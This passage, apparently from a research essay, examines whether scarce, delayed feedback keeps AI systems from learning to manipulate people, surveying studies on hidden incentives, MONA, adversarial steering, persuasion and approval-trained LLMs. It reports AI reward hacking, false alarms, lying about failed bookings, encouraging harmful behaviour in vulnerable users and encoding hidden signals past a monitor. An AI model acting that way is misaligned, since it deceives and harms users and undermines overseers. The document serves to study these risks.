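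Theorem 3 also doesn't establish how much optimization pressure is safe, or that every proxy has a safe amount. On Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, even the lightest search did harm until the reward model had about 1,200 computer-generated labels, at which point it began to help.

Developers limit optimization by penalizing KL divergence from the starting policy or by stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that in their language-model experiments the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. These limits are a safeguard because an agent needs to know how the world works to bring about an extreme outcome that wrongly gets a high proxy score. In their example, a humanoid robot with an untrained policy falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little damage.

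The woman is part of a household robot's environment, so her reactions teach it both what she wants and how she can be influenced. When reactions are scarce, the robot's reward model is a poor proxy for her wishes, but the robot also knows little about how to exploit that proxy. Scarce feedback slows manipulation only as long as the robot lacks this knowledge. If the robot's makers let it search through hundreds of candidate remarks, or rehearse with simulated people, it can become a strong optimizer while its reward model stays as poor as before. Scarce feedback then gives her no protection and may leave her worse off, because the reward model has more errors for the robot to exploit.

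## What slow feedback hides from a learner

Some kinds of influence take months to increase engagement. Suppose that in March a woman's kitchen robot starts putting things away in places it chooses. She can't find the scissors and grumbles. By June she has given up looking for things and asks the robot twenty times a day, and each question counts as engagement. This is manipulation because she would not endorse it if she understood it, but it lowers measured engagement for weeks before raising it.

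To learn this habit, the robot would have to connect the questions in June with what it did in March. Researchers call this credit assignment: working out which earlier action earned a later reward. Reinforcement learning usually values an action by all the rewards that follow it:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next one, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If each time step is a day and γ is 0.9, a reward 90 days away has less than a ten-thousandth of its full weight. With γ at 0.99, it keeps about 40%. A learner with γ at zero is myopic, so it would respond only to the grumbling and put the scissors back.

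A far-sighted robot instead has too few trials to learn from. Each trial lasts three months, so one home can run only four a year. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations takes 64 trials of each of two ways of tidying. One home would need 32 years to run all 128 trials, while a maker with 128 homes could run them at once and have the answer in three months.

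### Present, revealed and pursued

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish three things that people often confuse. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's score. It is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would learn that behaviour more often than chance. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden.

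In the kitchen example, the robot has an incentive to move the scissors whenever the woman's dependence raises later engagement. This incentive should stay hidden from a myopic robot, however much data it collects. It is revealed to a far-sighted robot, but with only four trials a year, the robot will probably wear out before acting on it. Pooling data across robots would remove the protection that slow feedback provides, but a short horizon should still prevent the manipulation.

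Krueger and colleagues built two small tests of how reliably a short horizon hides an incentive. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. That guess adds at least 0.25 to the squared error in the current round and reduces the error later. A learner that minimizes only the current round's error should never make it.

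The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward in each round.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns an agent half a point more now but loses it a full point in the next round. A myopic agent should therefore defect, and defecting counts as passing this test. An agent that cooperates is giving up points now to get more later, as the robot does when it puts up with the grumbling in March.

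### An outer loop that selects among learners

Myopic learners trained in the ordinary way almost always passed both tests. They often failed once Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner was still myopic, but those that had happened to cooperate in earlier rounds were benefiting from it at the time of selection, so their copies spread. Failures were more common with larger populations, of up to 1,000 learners, and with shorter intervals between selections.

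Selection had this effect even when it happened after every round. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperation correlates with good scores even though it lowers the score for the current round.

The same correlation misled a myopic Q-learner even without selection. In 10 of 30 runs, it ended up cooperating most of the time. When it switched to defecting, the first defection earned half a point, but each later one lost half a point. Its average for defecting soon fell below its average for cooperating, and it switched back. This happened only when the researchers gave the learner one bad memory of defecting and started it after a cooperative move. With an ordinary start, it always learned to defect.

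A myopic robot in one home could make this mistake. If it has kept things in its own places for weeks, the woman already depends on it on the days it tidies this way. It may then credit today's tidying with engagement that comes from the long habit. Switching at random between the two ways of tidying would break the correlation, but few families would put up with that.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each of 20 recommenders had its own copy of the site and learned to predict what users would click. Users became slightly more interested in the topic of the top article, and those who liked that article visited more often. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of visitors also changed faster, and typically only one type of user was left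 after a few hundred steps.

Users changed by design in this simulation, so recommenders should be compared at equal accuracy. Those trained with selection changed users less than the others did when accuracy was below about 60%, and more when it was above. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive that selection revealed. This is mildly reassuring about a household robot as long as it predicts people badly.

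### Moving learners between homes

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, moving each one after every step. A learner that sacrifices immediate reward therefore leaves the later benefit to whichever learner arrives next. If there are more copies than steps between selections, selection takes place before any learner returns to a copy it has influenced.

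Context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, and the Q-learner passed every time. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Swapping did not work on the simulated news site. The copies drifted apart, so recommenders were swapped between groups of users who wanted different things. When there was no selection, swapping slowed learning. When there was selection, it made no clear difference to how much users changed. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* and got a worse result. Swapping at first reduced the change in users' interests because the recommenders learned slowly, but it eventually made them more accurate and increased the change. They also point out that learners return to the same copies,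 so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

Their own method scores a recommender as if users' interests had developed without its influence. This reduced the change in interests with little loss of accuracy. But even a recommender that chose at random changed users somewhat, because users always grew fonder of what they saw. Using the method in the kitchen would require estimating how much the woman would have depended on a robot that left the scissors alone.

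Keeping a robot with one family is the opposite of context swapping. The robot encounters the effects of its own past behaviour every day, and any benefit from a family member's dependence goes to the robot that created that dependence. It is therefore well placed to benefit from slow influence even while it has little data, provided that its training rewards the later benefit.

The maker can supply that reward unintentionally by keeping whichever software version retains the most customers. This selection is an outer loop around training, like the engineers' choice among YouTube designs. If 10,000 homes are divided between two versions and about 80% of customers renew their subscriptions, the maker can reliably detect a difference in renewal rates of about 2.3 percentage points, by the rule of thumb. It can then keep the version with more renewals without knowing that customers renew because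 they can no longer find their scissors.

This loop is slow. A maker may compare a handful of versions a few times a year, whereas in population-based training the incentive appeared most strongly with large populations and frequent selection. A version with the scissors habit also has to exist before the maker can select it. The loop is more dangerous if the maker can judge versions without waiting for renewals.

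### Early signals for late outcomes

A robot can work around a delay by learning the value of the situations in between. Suppose it has learned that if the woman asks in April where the tea is, she will be asking about everything by June. It can then credit its tidying as soon as she asks about the tea. Q-learning passes credit backwards in this way, one step at a time. But the robot still has to learn the link between the question in April and those in June, and one home offers very few examples of it.

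A company with many users can learn such links quickly. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) did this for Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. They trained a model to make 39 predictions about a user after each reply, including whether the user would agree with the chatbot, gain an insight or return within a week. In simulated conversations, they generated four candidate replies at each turn and kept the one that scored best. A second model, trained on data from 110,000 users, then estimated how likely the user was to return.

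| What the replies were chosen to increase | Change in predicted returns |
|---|---|
| Return within one, three or seven days | +0.78 points |
| Agreement with the chatbot | +1.47 points |
| A mix of 26 predictions | +1.54 points |

Aiming directly for return visits worked worst, because one reply makes almost no predictable difference to whether somebody comes back next week. Aiming for agreement, which can be seen in the user's next message, worked nearly as well as aiming for the full mix. It also made users' messages shorter. Signs of distress fell too, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as people disclosing less.

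They then trained a chatbot on the mix and compared it with the existing version for three weeks, with about 6,700 users on each. The share of users who came back within a week rose by 2.6 points. Users also expressed more positive feelings and reported more insights, so the gain is not evidence of manipulation. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the same method could be used to pursue engagement alone. A kitchen robot with such a model could learn from an immediate reaction, such as a nod, what would otherwise take months to learn.

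Companies use the same idea to choose between versions of a product. A surrogate measure is an early measurement that stands in for a late outcome. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, define a surrogate index as a prediction of the late outcome from several early ones. If h is the prediction formula, then

estimated late effect = average h under the new version − average h under the old version

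The estimate is sound only if the early signals capture all of the late effect and their link to the outcome is causal. For example, people with a lot of free time use a product heavily in both the first week and the sixth month, but increasing use in the first week won't necessarily increase it in the sixth month.

The simplest surrogate is the same measure taken early, and it is often hard to improve on. Sigerson and colleagues drew on a workshop where 26 experts from online platforms and universities mostly agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. They cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, in which decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months 95% of the time. For most changes, a maker needn't wait long to learn which version keeps people engaged. The scissors habit is an exception because it draws complaints at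 first, so a two-week test would probably reject it.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes how Spotify combines early signals with ongoing learning to recommend new podcasts, aiming to raise listening over the next 60 days. Spotify's model starts with a prior based on complete listening histories for older shows. Each day it uses the latest listening data to update its estimate of the 60-day result and its uncertainty about that estimate. It then picks shows by Thompson sampling, as the mall robot did with its speaking styles. The company now uses this approach in a recommender that serves hundreds of millions of people.

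Building any of these predictors requires data from many users, but a finished one can run in a single home. A maker could learn from 10,000 earlier households which reactions in the first week go with heavy use in the third month, then install that predictor in a new robot. The woman's feedback would still be scarce, but the robot could learn from her first-week reactions without waiting until the third month.

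### What long experiments found

Checking whether a surrogate works still takes long experiments, and Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google ran such experiments on ads blindness, the tendency of people who see many poor ads to stop clicking on them. These changes in clicking are small, and ordinary fluctuations in how people respond to different ads can easily hide them.

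Google solved this by showing two groups of users different ads for months and then showing both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference had to come from what the users had learned. To follow the change as it happened, the researchers also drew a new group each day from people who normally saw the old ads. That day, the new group and the long-term group saw the same new ads, but only the long-term group had prior experience with them.

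The woman can't be her own comparison group, because she didn't also live through the same spring without the robot. Hohnhold and colleagues likewise measured changes in whole populations, never in one user. Each study typically took about three months, so even Google had only a few results to build a predictive model from. An inspector could use the same design to look for dependence on household robots, by giving two groups of homes different software for three months and then giving both the same software. If one group still asked the robot for more help than the other, its earlier software would have changed those families.

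Google's users benefited when the company looked at long-term effects. Google found that heavy advertising made people less willing to click, and it cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years. Sigerson and colleagues list similar cases. When YouTube ranked trashy and tabloid-style videos lower, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. Facebook switched off its penalties for clickbait and similar content for some users, who were more active after one month but less active after two years.

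None of the reversals they list involves a manipulative trick that was rewarded only after a delay, although companies have little reason to publish one. Delay can hide the penalties for manipulation as well as its rewards. If the woman switches the robot off in June because of its false stove alarms, a myopic learner never links the shutdown to the alarms. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve people's well-being, raises this objection to short-term feedback in general. Ratings of single replies favour agreement and validation, even when these do harm later.

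### Short horizons as a safeguard

Some researchers nevertheless want to shorten the training horizon deliberately. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind considers weakening optimization in general, on the intuition that exploiting a flawed reward takes more optimization pressure than doing the task properly. The argument that scarce, slow feedback curbs manipulation is similar. DeepMind expects weaker optimization to reduce performance too much, and sees more promise in limiting only how far ahead training optimizes for reward.

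*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this. The method keeps the immediate reward for each action but replaces all later rewards with approval, an overseer's advance judgement of whether the action will be useful. The system can still follow long plans, but only if their steps look sensible to the overseer. In the kitchen, someone would judge in March whether the new places for the scissors were a good idea, and the engagement in June would not be used in training.

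In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct tests so trivial that almost any program would pass them. With MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but wrote better programs. In another experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then decided on them using only its summaries. Nationality perfectly predicted the right answer in this artificial data, but a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model learned to convey nationality indirectly through its wording under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

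The safeguard does not prevent tricks that are rewarded within a single step, such as the false stove alarm. It also fails if approval depends on actual outcomes. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from each summary, the hidden signals returned. And because the system learns only plans that an overseer can follow, it misses good ones that nobody would have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using the method on current systems and recommend better monitoring instead.

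Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives an idea of how much task performance can suffer. In this small simulation, an agent is meant to push one box into a hole but can cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the original results, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of runs, while MONA with perfect approval led to no cheating and produced the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned model of it. The best version never cheated either, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, so the agent may have needed more practice.

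A household robot's maker would have to apply the same rule to its own decisions. If the maker trained each version with a short horizon and then kept the one with the most renewals, selection could bring back the scissors habit, as it brought back cooperation among Krueger and colleagues' myopic agents.

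## Influence learned from other people and used on a stranger

A robot can use a predictor trained on 10,000 households from its first day in a new home, before it has received any feedback there. The same may be true of a manipulative strategy learned from other people. Scarce and slow feedback limits only what a robot must learn from its own household, so it protects a resident only if the robot needs data on that person to influence them. Researchers have tested whether systems need such data using simple choices, a cooking game and political conversations, each time with people the system had not encountered before.

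### Practising on a model of earlier players

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs that steer people's choices in short computer tasks. They considered it unfeasible to train such a program directly on people, because people respond slowly and the program needs a great many examples. This is the same obstacle that the brake relies on, and they got around it in three steps:

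1. They recorded how people behave in a task when nobody is trying to steer them.
2. They fitted a neural network to the recordings, so that it predicted a player's next choice from the game so far.
3. They used reinforcement learning to train a second program, the adversary, to steer this network, and then tried the adversary on new people.

All the trial and error happened in simulation, so it used none of the new people's data.

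In the first task, players repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. A smiley face meant they had won a cent. The adversary decided in advance which squares would pay on each turn, and its goal was to make players prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't make the target pay more often. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the network to 484 earlier players and tested the adversary on 157 new ones, who chose the target 70% of the time. In simulations, the adversary rewarded the target when the player was likely to pick it. It placed the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to pick that square, so most went unseen.

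There are more than 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards over 100 turns. The researchers trained candidate adversaries for 100,000 to 900,000 iterations and kept the best. If each iteration had required one reaction from the woman, and she had reacted ten times a day, even 100,000 iterations would have taken 27 years.

The network updated its prediction from the new player's choices after every turn, so the adversary could use those choices to pick its next tactic. Neither program's weights changed. This is a simple case of in-context adaptation, in which behaviour changes because of the current interaction or stored memory, not further training. The adversary had already learned the tactics themselves from other people.

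In the second task, players had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared in 10% of the 350 turns. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols and had no data on the player, not even their responses. After training on a model of 770 earlier players, it caused 139 new players to make 11.7 errors on average, modestly more than the 9.5 made when the symbols came at random. It put more of the rare symbols late in the session, when people make more mistakes, but spread them out enough that players did not become alert again.

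The third task comes closest to manipulation in a home. An investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and can send some to a trustee. The experimenter triples whatever is sent, and the trustee decides how much to send back. Dezfouli and colleagues modelled 232 investors who had faced random repayments, then trained an adversary to play trustee and earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once investors trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Playing against 209 new investors, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. The method also works for a fair goal, since a second adversary, trained to equalize the two players' earnings, narrowed the gap in a test on 155 people.

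A kitchen robot with the first kind of policy might give only genuine safety warnings for months, then start raising false alarms once the woman trusts it. She could not have taught the robot this plan, because it works only once in each household.

### How accurate the simulated person has to be

An adversary trained in simulation depends on how accurately its model predicts people. In the task with two squares, the adversary steered the network it trained on to the target 76.4% of the time, compared with 70% for people. The gap was much larger when the model was wrong. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, the standard algorithm that Kiwi used. It steered Q-learners to the target 73.4% of the time, but steered the network fitted to people there only 58.1% of the time. The fitted network may also predict badly when an adversary pushes people into situations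 that the recordings don't cover.

A robot maker that has no recordings might ask a language model to play an elderly woman. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, a 2026 study, tested stand-ins of this kind. In the study, 391 people gave their views on a topic such as universal basic income, saw three messages from other people, and then gave their views again. A language model then played each participant, using the same messages and a profile that included the person's initial view, demographics and personality. The models had trouble reproducing how people changed their minds.

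A policy trained on poor stand-ins for real people may learn tricks that work only on the stand-ins. Developers run the same risk when they train chatbots on the approval of simulated users. Recordings from real homes would probably be better training data for a robot, and pooling data across homes would supply them.

### A tactic that appears in no recording

A system can learn to influence people from suitable recordings, without any simulated person. Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two players cook and deliver soup. The agent learned only from recorded games between people and could not practise.

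The first experiment used 25 recordings of 1,200 time steps each. In 20 of them, both players followed the ordinary rules. In the other five, one player also earned a small reward for moving ingredients onto counters, without the partner knowing. Hong and colleagues then changed the scoring. In one version, a soup counted double if the agent's human partner delivered it. The agent learned to put a plate on the counter near the partner and then fetch ingredients. In one game, the partner dropped an onion, took the plate and served the soup. Hong and colleagues checked the recordings and found no player who had used this tactic.

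The agent learned to influence its partner by combining parts of different recorded games. Its training, like Q-learning, credited each action with the value of the situation it led to. In some recordings, a player picked up a nearby plate and served soup, so having a plate near the partner received a high value. In others, a player picked up a plate by mistake and put it down. Because putting a plate down could lead to the first situation, training credited that action with the situation's value, although no recorded player had done it to influence a partner.

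An agent trained this way can easily overrate actions it has never seen. Hong and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training:

α · [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)]

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in situation s. The sum runs over all possible actions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows when the agent gives other actions higher values than the one the player took. This keeps the agent close to what people have done but still lets it combine their actions in new ways.

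Ten people then played with the agent and with several alternatives, for 30 games per method in each kitchen layout. The agent scored higher than programs that copied human play and a program that had practised in a simulator without people. In a second experiment, a version that also estimated the partner's current strategy learned to block the way to the onions until the partner went for tomatoes, which were worth more. When Hong and colleagues paired it with a scripted partner that always chose onions, it did about as well as the other methods, so its advantage with people came from changing what they did. But the same ten people took part in both experiments, too few to show how many others would respond this way.

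This result weakens the second of the four conditions for a manipulative habit, that the robot must first try the behaviour. Suppose a robot's genuine stove warning brings someone into the kitchen in one home, and in another home a person already in the kitchen stays for a long chat with the robot. A learner trained on both homes' logs and rewarded for conversation could combine the two and use a stove warning to start a chat, although neither robot had ever raised a false alarm.

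The cooking game made this much easier than it would be in a home. The agent had only six actions, the recordings captured everything that happened, and the researchers could recalculate the score at every step. Twenty-five recordings may be enough for such a simple game, but a robot's logs would omit much of what determines how the woman reacts, including her mood and what she has just heard on the phone.

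### Do personal details make a chatbot more persuasive?

Some researchers have tested whether language models persuade better when they know something about the listener.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people in the United States debated a social or political question for about ten minutes. Their opponent was either another person or GPT-4, and in half of the conditions the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants moved closer to its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. When GPT-4 lacked them too, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human opponents were not measurably more persuasive when they had the details.

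Because of a calculation error, the original article also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with the details than without them. The *Author Correction* (2026) reports that the details raised the odds by 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The 150 debates with each version of GPT-4 were too few to tell whether the details helped a great deal or not at all.

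*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to detect much smaller effects. The researchers assigned 76,977 UK adults to conversations on 707 political issues or to control groups. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. The simplest gave the model the person's opening view and reasons, and the others added details such as age, education and party. The table compares the average gain from personal information with gains from other changes.

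| Change to the system | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.43 |
| Reward model picks each reply, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing in the model's first training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model picks each reply, open models | 2.32 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

The average conversation shifted opinions by 9.4 points, of which personal information accounted for 0.43, less than a twentieth. That gain would also be hard for a single robot to discover. If single conversations vary equally in both comparisons, detecting a gain of 0.43 points takes about 28 times as many conversations as detecting a gain of 2.29 points.

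The reward model is the closest counterpart to a robot's strategy learned in other homes. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. They then used it in conversations with new participants to select the reply predicted to be most persuasive from 12 or 20 candidates.

Much of this influence was persuasion by argument, which people may well endorse. But the models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product of the persuasion and not its cause, because telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

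### Why the studies differ

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the corrected interval in the debate study includes small effects as well as large ones. The formats also differed. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so choosing an argument to suit the opponent may have mattered more. The models in the larger study had about seven turns to present evidence and, even without a profile, could respond to what participants wrote.

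How a system uses the details may also matter. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests this as the explanation for the conflicting findings. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar result from three experiments with 618 people. Messages matched to a reader's personality had inconsistent effects until the researchers made every version stick to the main features of the product or action it recommended.

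In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalized appeals raised more donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals tailored to a different kind of person than the recipient did worse than generic ones. This gives a new household some protection, because a robot that guesses what its owner is like from superficially similar customers may guess wrong and be less persuasive than if it had used a generic appeal.

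### What one household's data would add

Suppose a false alarm changes the number of thank-yous per hundred conversations by an amount that varies from home to home. Let this amount follow a normal distribution with average μ and spread τ. A robot that knows nothing about its household can use the alarm everywhere and gain μ on average. A robot that knew the exact effect in its own home would use the alarm only where it worked. Across all homes, its average gain would be

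μ · Φ(μ/τ) + τ · φ(μ/τ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point.

If μ and τ are both 10, the robot gains an average of 10 thank-yous without any household data and 10.8 with perfect knowledge. Scarce data would then protect the woman very little, even though the alarm reduces thank-yous in about 16% of homes. If μ is 0 and τ is still 10, a robot without household data gains nothing on average, while one with perfect knowledge gains 4. Scarce data does restrain the robot in this second case, because it has to learn whether the alarm increases thank-yous in its own household.

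Political persuasion seems to carry over from one person to another, since the same approach worked on most people and personal information added little. That may not hold for manipulation in a home. For example, a woman who once had a kitchen fire might respond to a stove alarm very differently from her neighbour.

A household robot gets little feedback on what works, but it can learn about a person quickly. A week of conversation could reveal a user's age, her worries and how often her daughter visits, long before the robot has been thanked often enough to tell which of two remarks works better. A language model can use such facts in its next sentence through in-context adaptation. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 addressed each participant's own conspiracy belief. Belief fell by about 21%, and the effect was still present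 two months later. The aim was benign, but the model needed no information about the participants beyond what they had told it.

### Five days with the same chatbot

A single debate is little guide to living with a robot, where trust and habit can build up. *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), came closer by following 992 people who talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's had no personal information from outside the current session.

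People felt closer to the chatbot each day, with an effect size of 0.19 per session. The rate was about the same in all three groups, and the average difference between any two groups was at most 0.08. Personalization also made no measurable difference to how many impossible suggestions people accepted from the AI in a final test. If closeness grows this way with a household robot, a lack of data on the household would do little to slow it.

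People whose chatbot remembered earlier sessions accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, and the number of personal details they shared rose faster. These results were exploratory and could be due to chance. After the first session, both personalized groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the third group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may be put off by a system that seems to have too much information about them too soon. However, the chatbot with a memory had nothing to remember in that session, so its extra instructions may have been the cause.

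Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the study can't separate growing closeness from people getting used to the daily questions. After the models heightened emotions in a pilot, the researchers told them not to, so a product designed to keep people talking might have a larger effect. Feeling close to a system doesn't always make people do what it asks. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their decisions about donations.

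Five days is also too short to show whether influence lasts. In the political study, 36% to 42% of the opinion change from GPT-4o remained after a month without further contact. A household robot could repeat its message every day. Repetition might maintain the effect, or it might teach people to ignore the message, as with the walking suggestions in HeartSteps. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI outside a paid survey. People would more readily talk to a robot that also finds the scissors and reminds them to take their tablets.

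## Language models trained on user approval

A language model has already picked up flattery, white lies and false alarms from its training text, so training it on approval might bring out manipulation far faster than Kiwi or Lindsey learned anything. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

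### Four settings with flawed feedback

The researchers chose four settings in which they expected approval to reward harmful replies.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: the user describes a temptation, such as gambling or theft | Support for giving in | To encourage the behaviour, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, which the user can't see | No mention of an error | To claim success, stall, or talk the user out of the trip |
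| Advice: the user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Politics: the user asks a slanted question | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The starting model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model with safety training. Before the experiment it behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some of the advice conversations. Each round of training had four steps:

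1. The current model holds one conversation from each of a fresh set of starting situations.
2. A second language model plays the user and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. Software marks the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignores the rest.
4. A training method called KTO makes replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second group less likely.

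Many training methods need a person to compare two replies to the same message. KTO can train a model on single replies rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which is the kind of feedback users give for free.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Williams and colleagues found this surprising, because the method explores new behaviour only through random variation in a model's replies. They saw the same change in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. A simpler method that only imitated the top-rated conversations gave similar results but was slower and less reliable.

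The selection step helps explain the speed. Suppose a trick appears in 1% of 160 conversations and always gets a top rating. On average it fills 1.6 of the ten thumbs-up places, or 16% of the examples that training reinforces. If the model copied those examples exactly, the trick would appear in 16% of the next round's conversations and could then fill all ten places. Actual training copies less exactly, but a rare trick with a large advantage can still spread in very few rounds.

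### What the prior supplies

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small artificial policy in which a trait that tended to accompany reward became more common, even though the trait itself was not rewarded. A trait that none of the available actions showed could not become more or less common.

A pretrained model rarely has this problem, because its replies to the same message already vary so much. Reflection AI gives a formula for how fast the average reward, R, rises during training:

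dR/dt = κη · σ_R

Here κη is the same constant as in its formula for the spread of behaviours, and σ_R is the standard deviation of reward among attempts at the same task. The formula's predictions for 318 runs had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains. By this formula, a model learns quickly when its replies earn very different rewards. Llama had far more options than Kiwi. It could answer a gambler with a warning, a referral to a counsellor or warm encouragement, and a gambler who wanted permission would rate these very differently.

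A language model can also apply what it learns in one situation to another. The version that Williams and colleagues trained to give harmful advice also lied consistently about bookings, even though it had not been trained on bookings. Similarly, a kitchen robot that gets thanks for agreeing with the woman about her diet might become more likely to tell her falsely that it has locked the door. If so, it would need less feedback than a learner that has to test each falsehood separately. However, the transfer was uneven and appeared only in some combinations of settings.

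### How long one home would need

According to the appendix, each round sampled 160 starting situations per environment and ran one conversation from each. The four settings contained between four and 24 sub-environments, such as flight booking or gambling. If "environment" means a sub-environment, a round had from 640 conversations for booking or politics to 3,840 for therapy with both kinds of user. If it means a whole setting, a round had 160.

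The table shows how long five such rounds would take, assuming ten rated conversations per home per day. Five is illustrative, because Williams and colleagues say that harmful behaviour appeared after a few rounds.

| Conversations per round | One home | 10,000 homes |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 days | 12 minutes |
| 640 | 320 days | 46 minutes |
| 3,840 | 5.3 years | 4.6 hours |

Scarce feedback would still slow the robot's learning, but for the smaller figures the delay is much shorter than the robot's working life. Learning in one home would take ten times as long if the robot had one long evening conversation a day instead of ten short ones.

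The researchers did not look for the smallest number of conversations that would work, so a robot might need fewer. They also trained on only an eighth of the conversations. A real user who comments only when a reply delights or annoys her does some of this selection herself. If the woman made five remarks a day and the robot spoke to her about 40 times a day, she would supply the 80 examples for a 640-conversation round in 16 days.

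The woman's thanks would be a much noisier training signal than the simulated ratings, though. The software computed each rating as an average over all the scores the simulated user might have given, which removed most of the random variation. Without that averaging, the robot could need several times as many conversations.

### Singling out the people who reward it

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. That is plausible for booking, where the error is hidden, but most people who ask a therapist for help with gambling don't want encouragement to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with some users who wanted support for the harmful behaviour, while the rest wanted the chatbot to talk them out of it.

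Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful replies, the trained model gave those users harmful encouragement and gave the rest appropriate advice. The model could distinguish the two groups by using notes about each user, which described the 2% as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In one pair of conversations that were nearly identical except for these notes, the model encouraged one user and cautioned the other.

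A short calculation shows why the model has to discriminate. Suppose a tactic raises the rating by g with a susceptible user and lowers it by l with anybody else. If p is the probability that the user is susceptible, the tactic pays only when

p · g > (1 − p) · l

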